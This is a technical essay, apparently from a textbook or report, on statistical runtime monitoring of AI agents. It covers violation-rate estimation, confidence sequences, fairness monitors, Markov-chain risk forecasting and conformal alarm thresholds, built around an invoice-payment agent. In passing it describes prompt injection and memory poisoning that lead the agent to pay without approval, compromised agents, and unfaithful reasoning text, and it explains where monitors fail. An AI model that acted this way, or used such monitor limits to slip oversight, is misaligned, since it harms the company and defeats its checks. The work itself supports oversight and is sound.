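
An unapproved payment violates the approval rule whether the agent makes one in half its runs or in one run in a million. The monitor gives the same verdict on the same events however they came about. Randomness matters when the company wants to know about the agent's other runs, including future ones.

Suppose the company can recover most mistaken payments and would accept an agent that pays without approval in at most 1% of runs. A monitor can't determine from a single run whether the agent meets this limit, and even a thousand runs can't settle it with certainty.

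### Requirements on one run, several runs and all runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, distinguish requirements on single traces from requirements on whole systems. Let T be the set of all traces that an agent can produce. The agent satisfies a trace property P if every one of its traces is in P:

T ⊆ P

A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, so it accepts or rejects the agent's whole set at once:

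T ∈ H

A requirement that the mean response time in each run be under one second is a trace property. If the mean is instead taken over all runs, the requirement is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. A limit on a probability is a third kind of requirement.

| Requirement | Kind | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays without approval | Trace property | One run with an unapproved payment |
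| Two customers who differ only in name always get the same decision | Hyperproperty | Two runs with different decisions |
| The agent pays without approval in at most 1% of runs | Limit on a probability | No finite number of runs, if the refutation has to be certain |

The 1% limit is not a trace property. Suppose it were, so that an agent met the limit exactly when all of its traces were in some set Q. Let t be a trace with an unapproved payment. An agent that produces t in 0.5% of its runs, and compliant traces otherwise, is within the limit, so t must be in Q. But then an agent that produces t in every run would also meet the limit, even though all of its runs contain an unapproved payment.

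Sets of traces can't express the limit either, because they don't record how often each trace occurs. An agent that produces t in 0.5% of runs and one that produces it in 50% can have the same set of possible traces. Clarkson and Schneider avoid this problem by including the probability of every step in the trace, which turns probabilistic requirements into hyperproperties. The invoice agent's log doesn't include these probabilities, so the company has to estimate probabilities from how often events occur.

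An estimate can always be wrong. Clarkson and Schneider point out that an observed mean response time, however far above the limit, could still fall below it if enough fast runs followed. Similarly, 100 unapproved payments in 100 runs could occur even if the true rate were 1%, although the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰.

### How many clean runs are enough

Imagine two agents. Agent A never pays without approval, while agent B does so at random in one run out of 1,000. The probability that agent B completes 100 runs without a violation is

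0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

After 100 clean runs, the company has therefore learned very little about which agent it has. If it started by thinking A and B were equally likely, it should now put the probability of A at only about 52.5%. More clean runs would raise that probability but could never rule out B, while a single unapproved payment would rule out A.

Clean runs can show that a high rate is implausible. If the true rate is 1% or more, the probability of n independent runs without a violation is at most 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be 5% or less:

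0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

The company needs 299 runs. For low rates, the number is roughly three divided by the rate:

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

"95% confidence" means that an agent with a rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% probability of being acceptable. That probability also depends on how many of the agents the company tests are bad.

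The test also rejects many agents that are within the limit. An agent with a violation rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of at least one violation in 299 runs. The company could plan a test that tolerates one violation, but it would then need 473 runs and would have to choose that plan before seeing any results.

Errors in the monitor carry over into the estimate. If the labelling function misses half of all unapproved payments, 299 runs with no alarms can only rule out a true rate of 2% or more.

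### When one run affects the next

The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the runs are independent. An agent with a memory can break this assumption. Suppose a supplier's email leads the agent to save the note "payments to Alder Print are already approved". Every later run with an Alder Print invoice may then contain a violation, even if all 299 earlier runs were clean, so the earlier runs provide no evidence about the later ones.

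Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate the same problem with two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and after each toss the system almost always keeps the same coin. In the long run, half of all tosses are heads. But a monitor that assumes there is only one coin will observe a long series of mostly heads and report with high confidence that the long-run share of heads is far from half.

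A monitor can allow for this dependence if it has an upper limit on the system's mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the system. Cano and colleagues give error bounds with and without such dependence. For a yes-or-no outcome, their bounds imply that a mixing time of τ multiplies the number of runs needed for the same precision by 9τ. If what the invoice agent saved kept affecting it for ten runs, an estimate that needs 1,000 independent runs would need 90,000. If the agent keeps notes forever, the company may have no limit to put into the formula.

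Starting each test run with an empty memory makes independence much more plausible. However, the estimate then applies to an agent with an empty memory, which may not be the agent the company uses.

### Models and users that change

A sample from March describes the agent in April only if nothing relevant has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists things that can drift after deployment, including the prompts, the model, the tools and the refusal policy. The company controls only some of these. Ferrando describes language models as continually updated and argues that monitoring has to adapt to their probabilistic behaviour.

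Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, looked for such changes by giving deployed models about 100 short tests, some daily and others less often. In a trial in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance may have worsened within days, and OpenAI then reported that it had changed the model after deployment. In the two-week main study in August, scores varied enough from day to day to change the models' rankings.

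The August results are weaker evidence of drift. A model whose answers vary at random gets different scores on different days even if nobody changes it, and none of the models showed a steady trend. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they took only four of the eleven groups of tests because they couldn't process images, and smaller samples produce noisier scores.

Users can change their behavior too, and attackers have a reason to. An email that triggers an unapproved payment once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. If an attacker finds such an email and keeps sending it, a failure rate measured on ordinary invoices won't predict how often unapproved payments occur.

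However much data a monitor collects, it still needs an assumption about how the system may change. Cano and colleagues show this with two systems, one that produces tails forever and one that switches to heads after some number of tosses. If the switch comes after a million tosses, a monitor that has observed a million can't tell the systems apart. It can report the exact share of heads so far, but it can't estimate the long-run share.

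A monitor can use change-point detection to watch for a shift in the violation rate. These methods compare recent results with a baseline and balance the number of false alarms against the delay in detecting a real change. The delay is long for rare violations. If the invoice agent's rate of unapproved payments jumps from zero to 1%, the first one will come, on average, at the hundredth run after the change.

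### Checking results as they arrive

The 299-run test is also valid only if the company runs it once. In practice, if the agent fails at run 120, somebody will edit the prompt and start again. If the edits do nothing and the failure rate stays at 1%, each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is about 40%.

A similar error arises when a team calculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run and stops as soon as the interval looks good. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) notes that people often monitor results this way, although it is known to produce many more false findings than the nominal 5%. An ordinary interval Cₙ for a rate p guarantees only that, for each n chosen in advance,

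Pr(p ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 0.95

A confidence sequence gives a stronger guarantee:

Pr(p ∈ Cₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95

As *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains, a confidence sequence stays valid when people look at the data continuously and stop whenever they like. One way to build it is to keep a running score against each candidate rate and discard the rate once its score is high enough. To test a rate of 1%, for example, the monitor could start with a score of 1 and update it after each run:

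after a clean run, multiply by 0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009

after an unapproved payment, multiply by 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

Each factor is the probability of the observation at a rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every run and rule out a rate of 1% or more as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 332 clean runs, compared with 299 for the fixed test. One violation raises this to 586 clean runs, but the company doesn't have to start again.

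This guarantee covers one unchanged agent. A company that tries ten versions of the prompt could require a score of 200 for each, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of them below 5%.

Estimating an unknown rate takes more runs than ruling out a high one. Under Cano and colleagues' formulas for independent runs, estimating a rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs if the company fixes the number in advance, and about 100,000 if the interval has to be right after every run. These formulas work for any rate, so they need far more data than methods designed for rare events.

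Confidence sequences also don't remove the need for independence. The method in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops sampling once the whole confidence interval lies above or below an allowed error rate. It draws separate answers from the same model to the same prompt, so independence is a reasonable assumption there, but it is less reasonable for a month of invoices handled by an agent with memory of earlier invoices.

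### Two customers who differ only in name

Suppose the company also uses an agent to decide refund requests, and requires it to treat customers alike if they differ only in name. If the agent were deterministic, a single pair of requests that differed only in the customer's name but received different decisions would show that it violates this requirement.

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built monitors that look for such pairs. After each decision, the monitor searches all earlier ones and raises an alarm if a similar input led to a dissimilar output. It also lists those earlier cases for a person to examine. Gupta and colleagues model the decision-maker as a function, which always gives the same output for the same input. Under that assumption, an alarm proves that the system itself treats similar inputs differently.

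For a random agent, an alarm still correctly reports that two similar customers got different decisions, but it doesn't show that the name made the difference. The same customer could have got two different decisions by asking twice. Compare two agents:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a refund with the name Anna | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of a refund with the name Fatima | 50% | 70% |
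| Share of Anna–Fatima pairs with different decisions | 50% | 34% |

Half of Agent C's pairs differ, even though it ignores the name. A company that chose the agent with fewer differing pairs would choose Agent D, which discriminates by favouring Anna.

The requirement has to concern probabilities. For every request x apart from the name:

Pr(refund | x, Anna) = Pr(refund | x, Fatima)

Clarkson and Schneider define a closely related requirement for computer security, called probabilistic noninterference. Under this requirement, secret inputs must not change the probability of anything an outsider can observe. Here the name corresponds to the secret input and the decision to the observation.

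The company can test this by submitting the same request many times under each name, in separate sessions and random order, and comparing the shares of refunds. About 62 requests per name would give an 80% chance of detecting agent D's bias with a test at the usual 5% level. If the chances of a refund were 52% and 50%, the company would need about 9,800 requests per name. The test should also cover many different requests, because a bias may appear only in some. If the decision comes at the end of a long run, restarting from a saved point could reduce the noise from earlier steps, as a later section explains.

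*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports comparisons of this kind in hiring, lending and medical triage, using profiles that differed only in names suggesting race and gender. The paper also corrects the easy mistake of comparing the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups of names with the difference between two repeated runs. The range of six random numbers is usually larger than the difference between two, so even without any bias, this comparison makes the gap look about 2.25 times as large as the noise.

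After the correction, four of the hiring comparisons still showed an effect, and names suggesting white men scored lowest in all four. The effects were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the ordinary variation between calls, so an individual decision provides almost no evidence about the bias.

The company could also remove the name before the request reaches the model. The name then can't affect the decision unless it appears elsewhere in the request, such as in an email address.

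### Monitoring fairness during operation

A controlled test needs made-up requests. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, instead monitor the decisions that a deployed system makes about real people. In one of their examples, a bank grants or refuses loans, and the monitor estimates

Pr(loan | group A) − Pr(loan | group B)

After every decision, the monitor takes less than a millisecond to output an interval for this difference and a confidence level. It needs counters because automata like the one for the approval rule can't check statistical properties.

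Henzinger and colleagues offer two guarantees. A "pointwise sound" monitor gives an interval that has a high probability of being right at any given step, although over an endless run it will almost surely be wrong at some point. With a "uniformly sound" monitor, there is a high probability that every interval is right, as in a confidence sequence. Both assume that the system is a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state. If the monitor can't observe the whole state, it also needs a limit on the mixing time, and the system must have been running long enough to settle into stable behaviour.

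These assumptions are plausible for a fixed program that scores loan applications, but harder to defend for an agent whose model, memory and instructions change. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) makes such monitors easier to write by adding operators for conditional probabilities to an existing rule language, but the monitors still depend on these assumptions.

A difference between groups also isn't evidence that the name mattered. If customers in group B more often ask after the refund period has ended, they will get fewer refunds even if the agent never considers the name. Comparing only customers who are entitled to a refund removes this cause. The controlled test removes all such causes, but only for the requests that somebody thought to include.

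### Hyperproperties that no monitor can check

A monitor can't settle some requirements on several runs, however many runs it reads. In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) compare two rules. The first requires every pair of runs to agree on when some event happens. A monitor can detect a violation from two runs but can never confirm the rule, because another run might disagree. The second requires every run to have some other run that agrees with it. Here the monitor usually can't detect a violation either, because a matching run might still appear. They prove that many rules of the form "for every run there exists another" are unmonitorable for this reason.

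A fairness rule might require that whenever the agent refuses a request from Fatima, it could also have refused the same request from Anna. A monitor can't show that an agent has broken this rule. Even if it could, the rule would be a poor one for a random agent, because an agent that refuses Fatima 90% of the time and Anna 1% of the time satisfies it.

Stucki and colleagues get further by analysing the system's program as well as its runs, which lets the monitor rule out some runs as impossible. This might work for the ordinary code around an agent, but nobody can currently analyse a large language model this way.

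### Repeated runs of the same task

Benchmarks have their own ways of measuring how much an agent's results vary. Tau-bench, the collection of airline and retail tasks used in several earlier experiments, introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with a success rate of p and independent attempts:

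pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass^k is 43%, while pass@k is almost 100%. An agent that writes code can make several attempts and keep one that passes the tests, so pass@k may suit it. The invoice agent can't take back a bad payment, so the company needs pass^k.

According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o solved 61% of tau-bench's retail tasks on the first attempt in 2024, but only 25% on all eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved only about 2% of them all eight times. The actual figure was higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

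Newer models are much more accurate but still inconsistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. They found that outcome consistency was low for all of them, and that agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. They measure consistency for a task with an observed success rate of p as

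(2p − 1)²

This measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A high value is therefore good only if the agent also succeeds.

The most recent models broke tau-bench's rules much less often. For all models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that acts correctly can be marked as failing on every run.

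The same study shows that turning off random sampling isn't enough to make an agent deterministic. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero, but outcomes still varied. They attribute this to technical causes such as small rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical requests and scored how similar the resulting runs were. The average similarity was 0.87 for the choice and order of tools but 0.69 for the arguments. This suggests that, for the invoice agent, a rule about the order of approval and payment would give more consistent verdicts across runs than a rule about payees or amounts, which would therefore need more repetitions.

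An average over tasks can also hide changes in reliability on individual tasks. If an update makes the agent more reliable with one supplier's invoices and less reliable with another's, pass^k may barely change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore uses paired statistical tests to compare repeated runs of each task before and after a change.

### Has runtime verification turned into statistics?

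Any conclusion about the rate of violations over hundreds of runs comes from ordinary statistics and depends on its assumptions, whichever tool produced the individual verdicts. A sceptic could therefore object that the temporal logic no longer contributes much, which is correct for this final step.

But the logic determines what the company counts. A formula applies the same definition of "unapproved payment" to every run, so two auditors with the same labelled traces get the same number. Each violation also comes with a trace that engineers can use to find the cause. And because monitoring takes little compute, the company can count violations in every production run instead of a small test sample.

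The company no longer gets a final verdict, as it could for a single run. A claim that the rate is below 1% will sometimes be wrong even when all its assumptions hold, and the traces alone can't show that those assumptions hold. As with any monitoring, the rate also covers only the kinds of cases the system received. Henzinger and colleagues contrast their monitors, which take whatever sequence the deployed system produces, with statistical verification, which draws runs at random to judge the system.

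A low violation rate also doesn't rule out a violation in any particular run. At a rate of 0.1%, a company that processes 10,000 invoices a year in separate runs should expect about ten unapproved payments. Estimating how one unfinished run will end takes different methods, which the next section covers.

For a rule like this one, enforcement is usually the better choice. If ordinary code refuses every payment without a matching approval, the company doesn't need to estimate how often the model proposes an unapproved payment. Statistics are then more useful for checking the enforcement. For example, people could review 299 randomly chosen runs in which the monitor found nothing wrong. If they find no violations, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the runs the monitor passes contain a violation.

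## Monitors that estimate how a run will end

After event 4 of the invoice run, the agent has read an invoice and looked up past payments, but has neither asked for approval nor paid. A three-valued monitor reports "undecided", and a violation rate measured over thousands of other runs describes this one only on average. A manager who still has time to step in would rather know

Pr(the finished run satisfies the rule | the events so far)

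Estimating this probability requires a model of what tends to happen next. The monitor can use the language model itself by sampling several continuations, as described in the section on blocking. Most other methods use a simpler model, which engineers either know in advance or learn from recorded runs.

### Markov chains and hidden Markov models

A Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state, consists of states and a probability for each possible step between them. Suppose an invoice that awaits approval has a 70% chance of approval in the next hour, a 10% chance of refusal and a 20% chance of still waiting. The probability x that a manager eventually approves it then satisfies

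x = 0.7 + 0.2x, so x = 0.875

In a hidden Markov model, the monitor receives only the observations that states produce, not the states themselves, and several states may produce the same observation. For example, an agent doing its task and an agent following an instruction planted in an email may both look up a supplier.

### A verdict from the states seen so far

Fischer's monitor is meant for rules that a three-valued monitor can never settle, such as "every request is eventually answered". It assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, but it doesn't need to know the chain's size or its exact probabilities. At each step, it does the following:

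1. Combine the system's current state with the state of an automaton for the rule, which records, for example, whether a request is still open.
2. Build a chain from all the combined states and steps seen so far, and give each step the share of times that the trace took it.
3. Find the set of states that this chain can enter but never leave.
4. Report "true" if a run that visits all of those states again and again satisfies the rule, and "false" otherwise.

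Fischer proves that no chain is more likely to have produced the trace than the one in step 2. In that chain, the rule holds with probability 0 or 1, because a trace is a single path and so its chain has only one set of states with no way out. With probability 1, a run enters that set and visits every state in it infinitely often, so the rule's automaton gives the same result for practically all runs.

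One example is a support system with four states: idle (I), request received (R), searching the records (S) and answer sent (A). The monitor's only information is that every possible step has a probability of at least 0.1.

| Trace | Verdict | Fewest departures from a state in the final set | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I R A I R A I R A I | true | 3 | 1.37 |
| … then R S | none, because S is new | – | – |
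| … then S | false | 1 | 1.11 |
| … then nine more S | false | 10 | 2.87 |
| … then A | true | 3 | 1.37 |

After three answered requests, the chain is a loop in which an answer follows every request. When the system searches twice in a row, S becomes the only state with no observed transition to another state, so the verdict changes to "false". The answer in the last row adds a transition out of S, and the verdict changes back.

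The confidence depends on m, the number in the third column, and on the lower limit p_min for the probability of a step:

confidence = (1 / (1 − p_min))ᵐ

The verdict can be wrong only if some state in the final set has an exit that the trace has never taken. The trace has left that state at least m times by other routes, and each time the chance of taking the exit would have been at least p_min. A confidence of 1.37 therefore means that the trace is at least 1.37 times as likely under the chain built from it as under any chain in which the verdict could be wrong.

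This confidence is not the probability that the verdict is right, which would depend on how plausible each possible system was beforehand. Fischer argues that such prior probabilities make little sense for systems that people design. To reach a confidence of 20, the support system would have to answer 29 requests in a row if p_min is 0.1, and 299 if it is 0.01. Ruling out a 1% violation rate also takes 299 clean runs, because both calculations find how many times in a row an event with a probability of at least 1% could plausibly fail to occur.

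With probability 1, the monitor's verdict is correct from some point on, and its confidence then grows without limit. But the monitor can't detect when it has reached that point, and the wait can be long. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) studies a related monitor that restarts a system until one of its runs satisfies the rule. The paper describes chains of n states in which even a monitor that is given the whole chain needs at least 2ⁿ steps on average before its last restart, which is more than a million steps for 20 states.

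### Do the assumptions fit an agent?

Fischer's theorems concern finite Markov chains in general. The next few paragraphs apply them to language-model agents by arguing from the definitions, and this application is not a published result.

An agent with a bounded context has finitely many states if its environment does too. However, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a 1,000-token context can hold 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different sequences. A guarantee about what eventually happens in a chain of that size has no practical value.

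The monitor must also see the whole state. Esparza and colleagues point out that this makes up for not knowing the system, because the monitor can recognise a state it has seen before. A log of tool calls leaves out things that can affect what happens next, such as the agent's full context, the unread emails in the inbox, or whether the manager is on holiday.

The lower limit on probabilities is a problem because an agent's outputs are long. If the sampling program never picks a token with a probability below 1%, a particular output of 50 tokens can still have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if p_min were one in a million, a confidence of 20 would require about three million departures from every state in the final set. Dropping the limit doesn't help, because an exit could then always be too rare for the trace to provide evidence against it, so the confidence would stay at 1.

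The hardest assumption to meet is that states recur. Xiao and colleagues define the state of an agent's session to include the full history of events, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) likewise treats each action as a function of the whole history. Every step adds an event, so no state occurs twice. Until the rule is settled, Fischer's monitor gives no verdict while the latest state is new, so on such a trace it would give no verdict before then. Software that shortens a full context could make a state repeat exactly, but this is unlikely.

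An engineer can make states recur by replacing the history with a summary, such as the type of the latest tool call, but the next step may then depend on something the summary leaves out. Suppose the program around the support agent allows 12 searches per request and then forces an answer. After the eleventh search in the table, the confidence that no answer will come is 2.87 and rising, although the agent will answer in two steps.

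A summary can also mix different kinds of runs. If one run in ten contains a planted instruction, and the agent pays without approval in half of those runs, a chain that leaves out the instruction estimates a 5% risk for every run. The true risk is 50% in runs with the instruction and zero in the others.

How much a summary loses depends on the task. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail its task, then built small automata, averaging between 5 and 32 states, from the same sorted events. The automata kept about 91% of the network's score for ranking risky moments above safe ones. This suggests a few states can hold much of the useful information about task failure. The result is weaker evidence for rare violations such as an attack, where one forgotten sentence may matter more than the rest of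 the run.

Fischer's method is more promising for the ordinary software around an agent, such as an invoice queue that has a few statuses and returns to the same states every day. Even there, the method assumes that the next step depends only on the current status.

### When the monitor can't see the state

If engineers have a complete hidden Markov model of a system, a monitor can work out which states are likely from what it has observed. van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, illustrate this with a car whose sensor can't distinguish an icy road from having slid off the road. Suppose the sensor reports dry, icy, icy. In their model, this happens with the car still on the road with probability 9/40, and with the car off the road with probability 13/40. The risk given these readings is

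(13/40) / (9/40 + 13/40) = 13/22 ≈ 59%

This is the risk that the car is in danger now. To forecast how a run will end, an engineer can instead set each state's risk to the probability of a later violation from that state.

van der Maas and Junges also build small automata that raise an alarm for exactly the sequences above a chosen risk, up to a fixed length. In the example, with a threshold of 25% and at most three readings, the correct automaton raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row. Checking such an automaton is a coNP-complete problem, which probably means that no method is fast in every case. Their prototype has nevertheless proved monitors correct on 10²² sequences. The proof is only as good as the model, and nobody has a reliable model of this kind for a language-model agent.

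An easier task is to decide which of two known models produced a run, for example a model of a normal agent or a model of a compromised one. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2016) does this by comparing the probability of the observations under each model. If the models are distinguishable, the chance of choosing the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of observations.

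A short run may still not contain enough evidence to tell a compromised agent from a normal one. If a normal agent checks the payment history before 60% of its actions and a compromised one before 40%, independently each time, the best guess is wrong about 29% of the time after eight actions and about 2% of the time after 100.

Some pairs of models differ in ways that a monitor cannot reliably detect from a single run. For example, if two agents behave differently only in their first step, the rest of the run adds no evidence about which agent produced it. Many runs of the same agent would reveal the difference. Kiefer and Sistla give an efficient test for whether a pair has this problem.

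A monitor with access to the model's internals can observe more of the hidden state. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) found that a language model's internal activations predicted failure before its behaviour was as informative. Companies that use a model through a provider usually can't read these activations.

### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs. An earlier version of the system was called Pro2Guard. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is an abstract state. The system then counts the steps between these states, and adds one to the count of every step that is physically possible so that a step missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero:

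probability of a step from i to j = (times seen + 1) / (departures from i + possible next states)

During a run, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter. With θ = 0.7, it intervenes when the predicted risk exceeds 30%.

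Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task as training data.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

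The strictest stopping rule cut unsafe runs by 94%, but it also cut completed tasks by 82%. When the monitor warned the agent at the same threshold instead of stopping it, the agent completed many more tasks, presumably because it could change its plan and continue.

The warning times come from a second test, on a driving simulator whose control system contains no language model. At θ = 0.3, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation, and the monitor flagged none of the safe drives. At θ = 0.5, it flagged 75% of the safe drives. At θ = 0.7, it gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but flagged every safe drive. A warning time means little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that warned at the start of every drive would have the longest warning times.

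Thirty runs are also too few for the method's statistical guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 driving runs, and 530 to about 100,000 household runs for a stronger version of the guarantee. They name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results. More runs would not remove this threat, because the guarantee doesn't cover errors from conditions that the experts left out.

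### Conformal prediction

A monitor can limit false alarms even if its risk scores are poor. Suppose a company has records of 99 compliant runs. It notes the highest risk score the monitor gave at any step of each run, and sets the alarm threshold at the 90th smallest of these scores. If the next compliant run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10%.

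This is an application of conformal prediction. For n past runs and an allowed false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The method requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable (*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, 2025), which means their order carries no information. A new model version or a new kind of attack can break this condition.

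The steps within one run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore warns that applying the method separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run. With a 5% false alarm rate at each of 20 independent steps, 64% of compliant runs would trigger an alarm. Using the highest score of each run avoids this problem. *CoFineLLM* (2025) similarly calibrates on the worst step of each robot mission.

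*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) also uses the highest score, but first improves the scores by estimating how much more common a sequence of scores is among failed runs than among successful ones. With the paper's settings, the method needs at least 49 successful runs to keep false alarms below 10%, and 765 to keep them below 1%.

They also show that well-calibrated scores are not enough to control false alarms over a whole run. In one question-answering test, they allowed a false alarm rate of 40%. Raising an alarm whenever the original score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failed runs but also flagged 60% of successful ones. Their method caught 78% of failed runs and flagged 31% of successful ones.

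Huang and colleagues set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate in a similar way. On four collections of agent tasks, their monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs on average. In one failed run of 20 steps, it first raised an alarm at step 13. But the monitor was trained to predict whether the agent would complete its task, not whether it would follow a rule. When the researchers checked five rules on retail tasks, 21 of 265 successful runs had broken at least one. A company that wants warnings about unapproved payments should therefore train its monitor on the verdicts of a rule monitor.

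When violations are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. If 10 of 1,000 invoice runs would end in a violation, a monitor that catches 93% of those 10 and flags 10% of the other 990 raises about 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

### What a 30% warning means

A risk forecast is calibrated if, among cases where the monitor reports a 30% risk, about 30% end in a violation when nobody intervenes. About seven in ten of the warnings an operator acts on at this level will therefore concern runs that would have been fine, so a harmless outcome after one warning doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

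Whether to act depends on what each mistake costs. If a check costs c, always prevents the violation, and a violation costs L, the operator should check whenever

risk × L > c

If checking a payment of 1,840 euros takes 10 euros of a manager's time, the check is worth making whenever the risk of losing the money is above about 0.5%. A company that waits until the monitor estimates a 30% risk would let through many payments worth checking. The same 30% estimate would be a poor reason to stop a cheap task that is easy to correct afterwards.

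Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 1% of runs end in a violation, a monitor that always reports a risk of 1% is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose which runs to check.

A simple test can detect forecasts that are too high. If every forecast correctly uses all the events so far, and a share b of runs end in a violation without intervention, then at most b / 0.3 of runs should ever reach a forecast of 30%. With b = 1%, that is about one run in 30, so if a third of runs reach 30%, the forecasts are wrong. Likewise, ProbGuard gave 30% warnings on every safe drive, which could be right only if at least 30% of comparable drives ended in a violation. ProbGuard trained its chains on scenarios chosen to produce violations, so its predicted risks were probably too high for ordinary driving.

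A predictor that is well calibrated on one agent may not be on another. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a predictor of success and failure on programming tasks, each time with an agent excluded from its training data. Calibration did not break down generally across the ten agents, but the predictor overstated GPT-5 mini's success rate by about 14 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate by about 11. A company that changes its agent's model should therefore check the forecasts again before relying on them.

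If a manager stops every run with a 30% warning, nobody learns how many would have broken the rule, which makes the monitor's calibration harder to check. The company can instead let flagged runs continue in a test environment with no real money. With 100 such runs and a true risk of 30%, the observed share will usually fall between 21% and 39%, so the test can easily miss small calibration errors.

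A monitor's usefulness also depends on how people respond to its warnings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that the same estimate can lead to too much trust, needless escalation or alarm fatigue, depending on how the system presents it. It recommends judging warnings by successful interventions, missed failures and false alarms, as well as the accuracy of the score. In the invoice agent example, a calibrated warning will not prevent an unapproved payment if the manager has learned to dismiss it.

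## Reasons, alternatives and replays

Suppose an auditor reviews the invoice run after the payment. The monitor found no violation, and every label was correct. The auditor still cannot tell from the monitor's verdict why the agent asked for approval, whether it would have paid after a refusal, or whether an engineer can reproduce the run.

### Three agents with the same trace

Imagine three versions of the invoice agent:

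- Agent E asks for approval because the company's instructions require it.
- Agent F has lost that instruction, perhaps because its software replaced older messages with a summary. It asks in about half of its runs.
- Agent G asks because every invoice so far has contained the words "for approval".

On a day when agent F happens to ask, the traces of all three agents contain the same eight events and get the same verdict. Repeated runs would soon show that agent F doesn't always ask, but they wouldn't reveal the problem with agent G until a supplier sent an invoice without those words. To find the problem earlier, the company has to know what causes the agent to ask, and the obvious place to look is its reasoning text.

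### Does the reasoning text give the real reason?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what caused the action. Agent G's would be unfaithful if, for example, it wrote "company policy requires approval", which sounds right, but asked for approval for a different reason.

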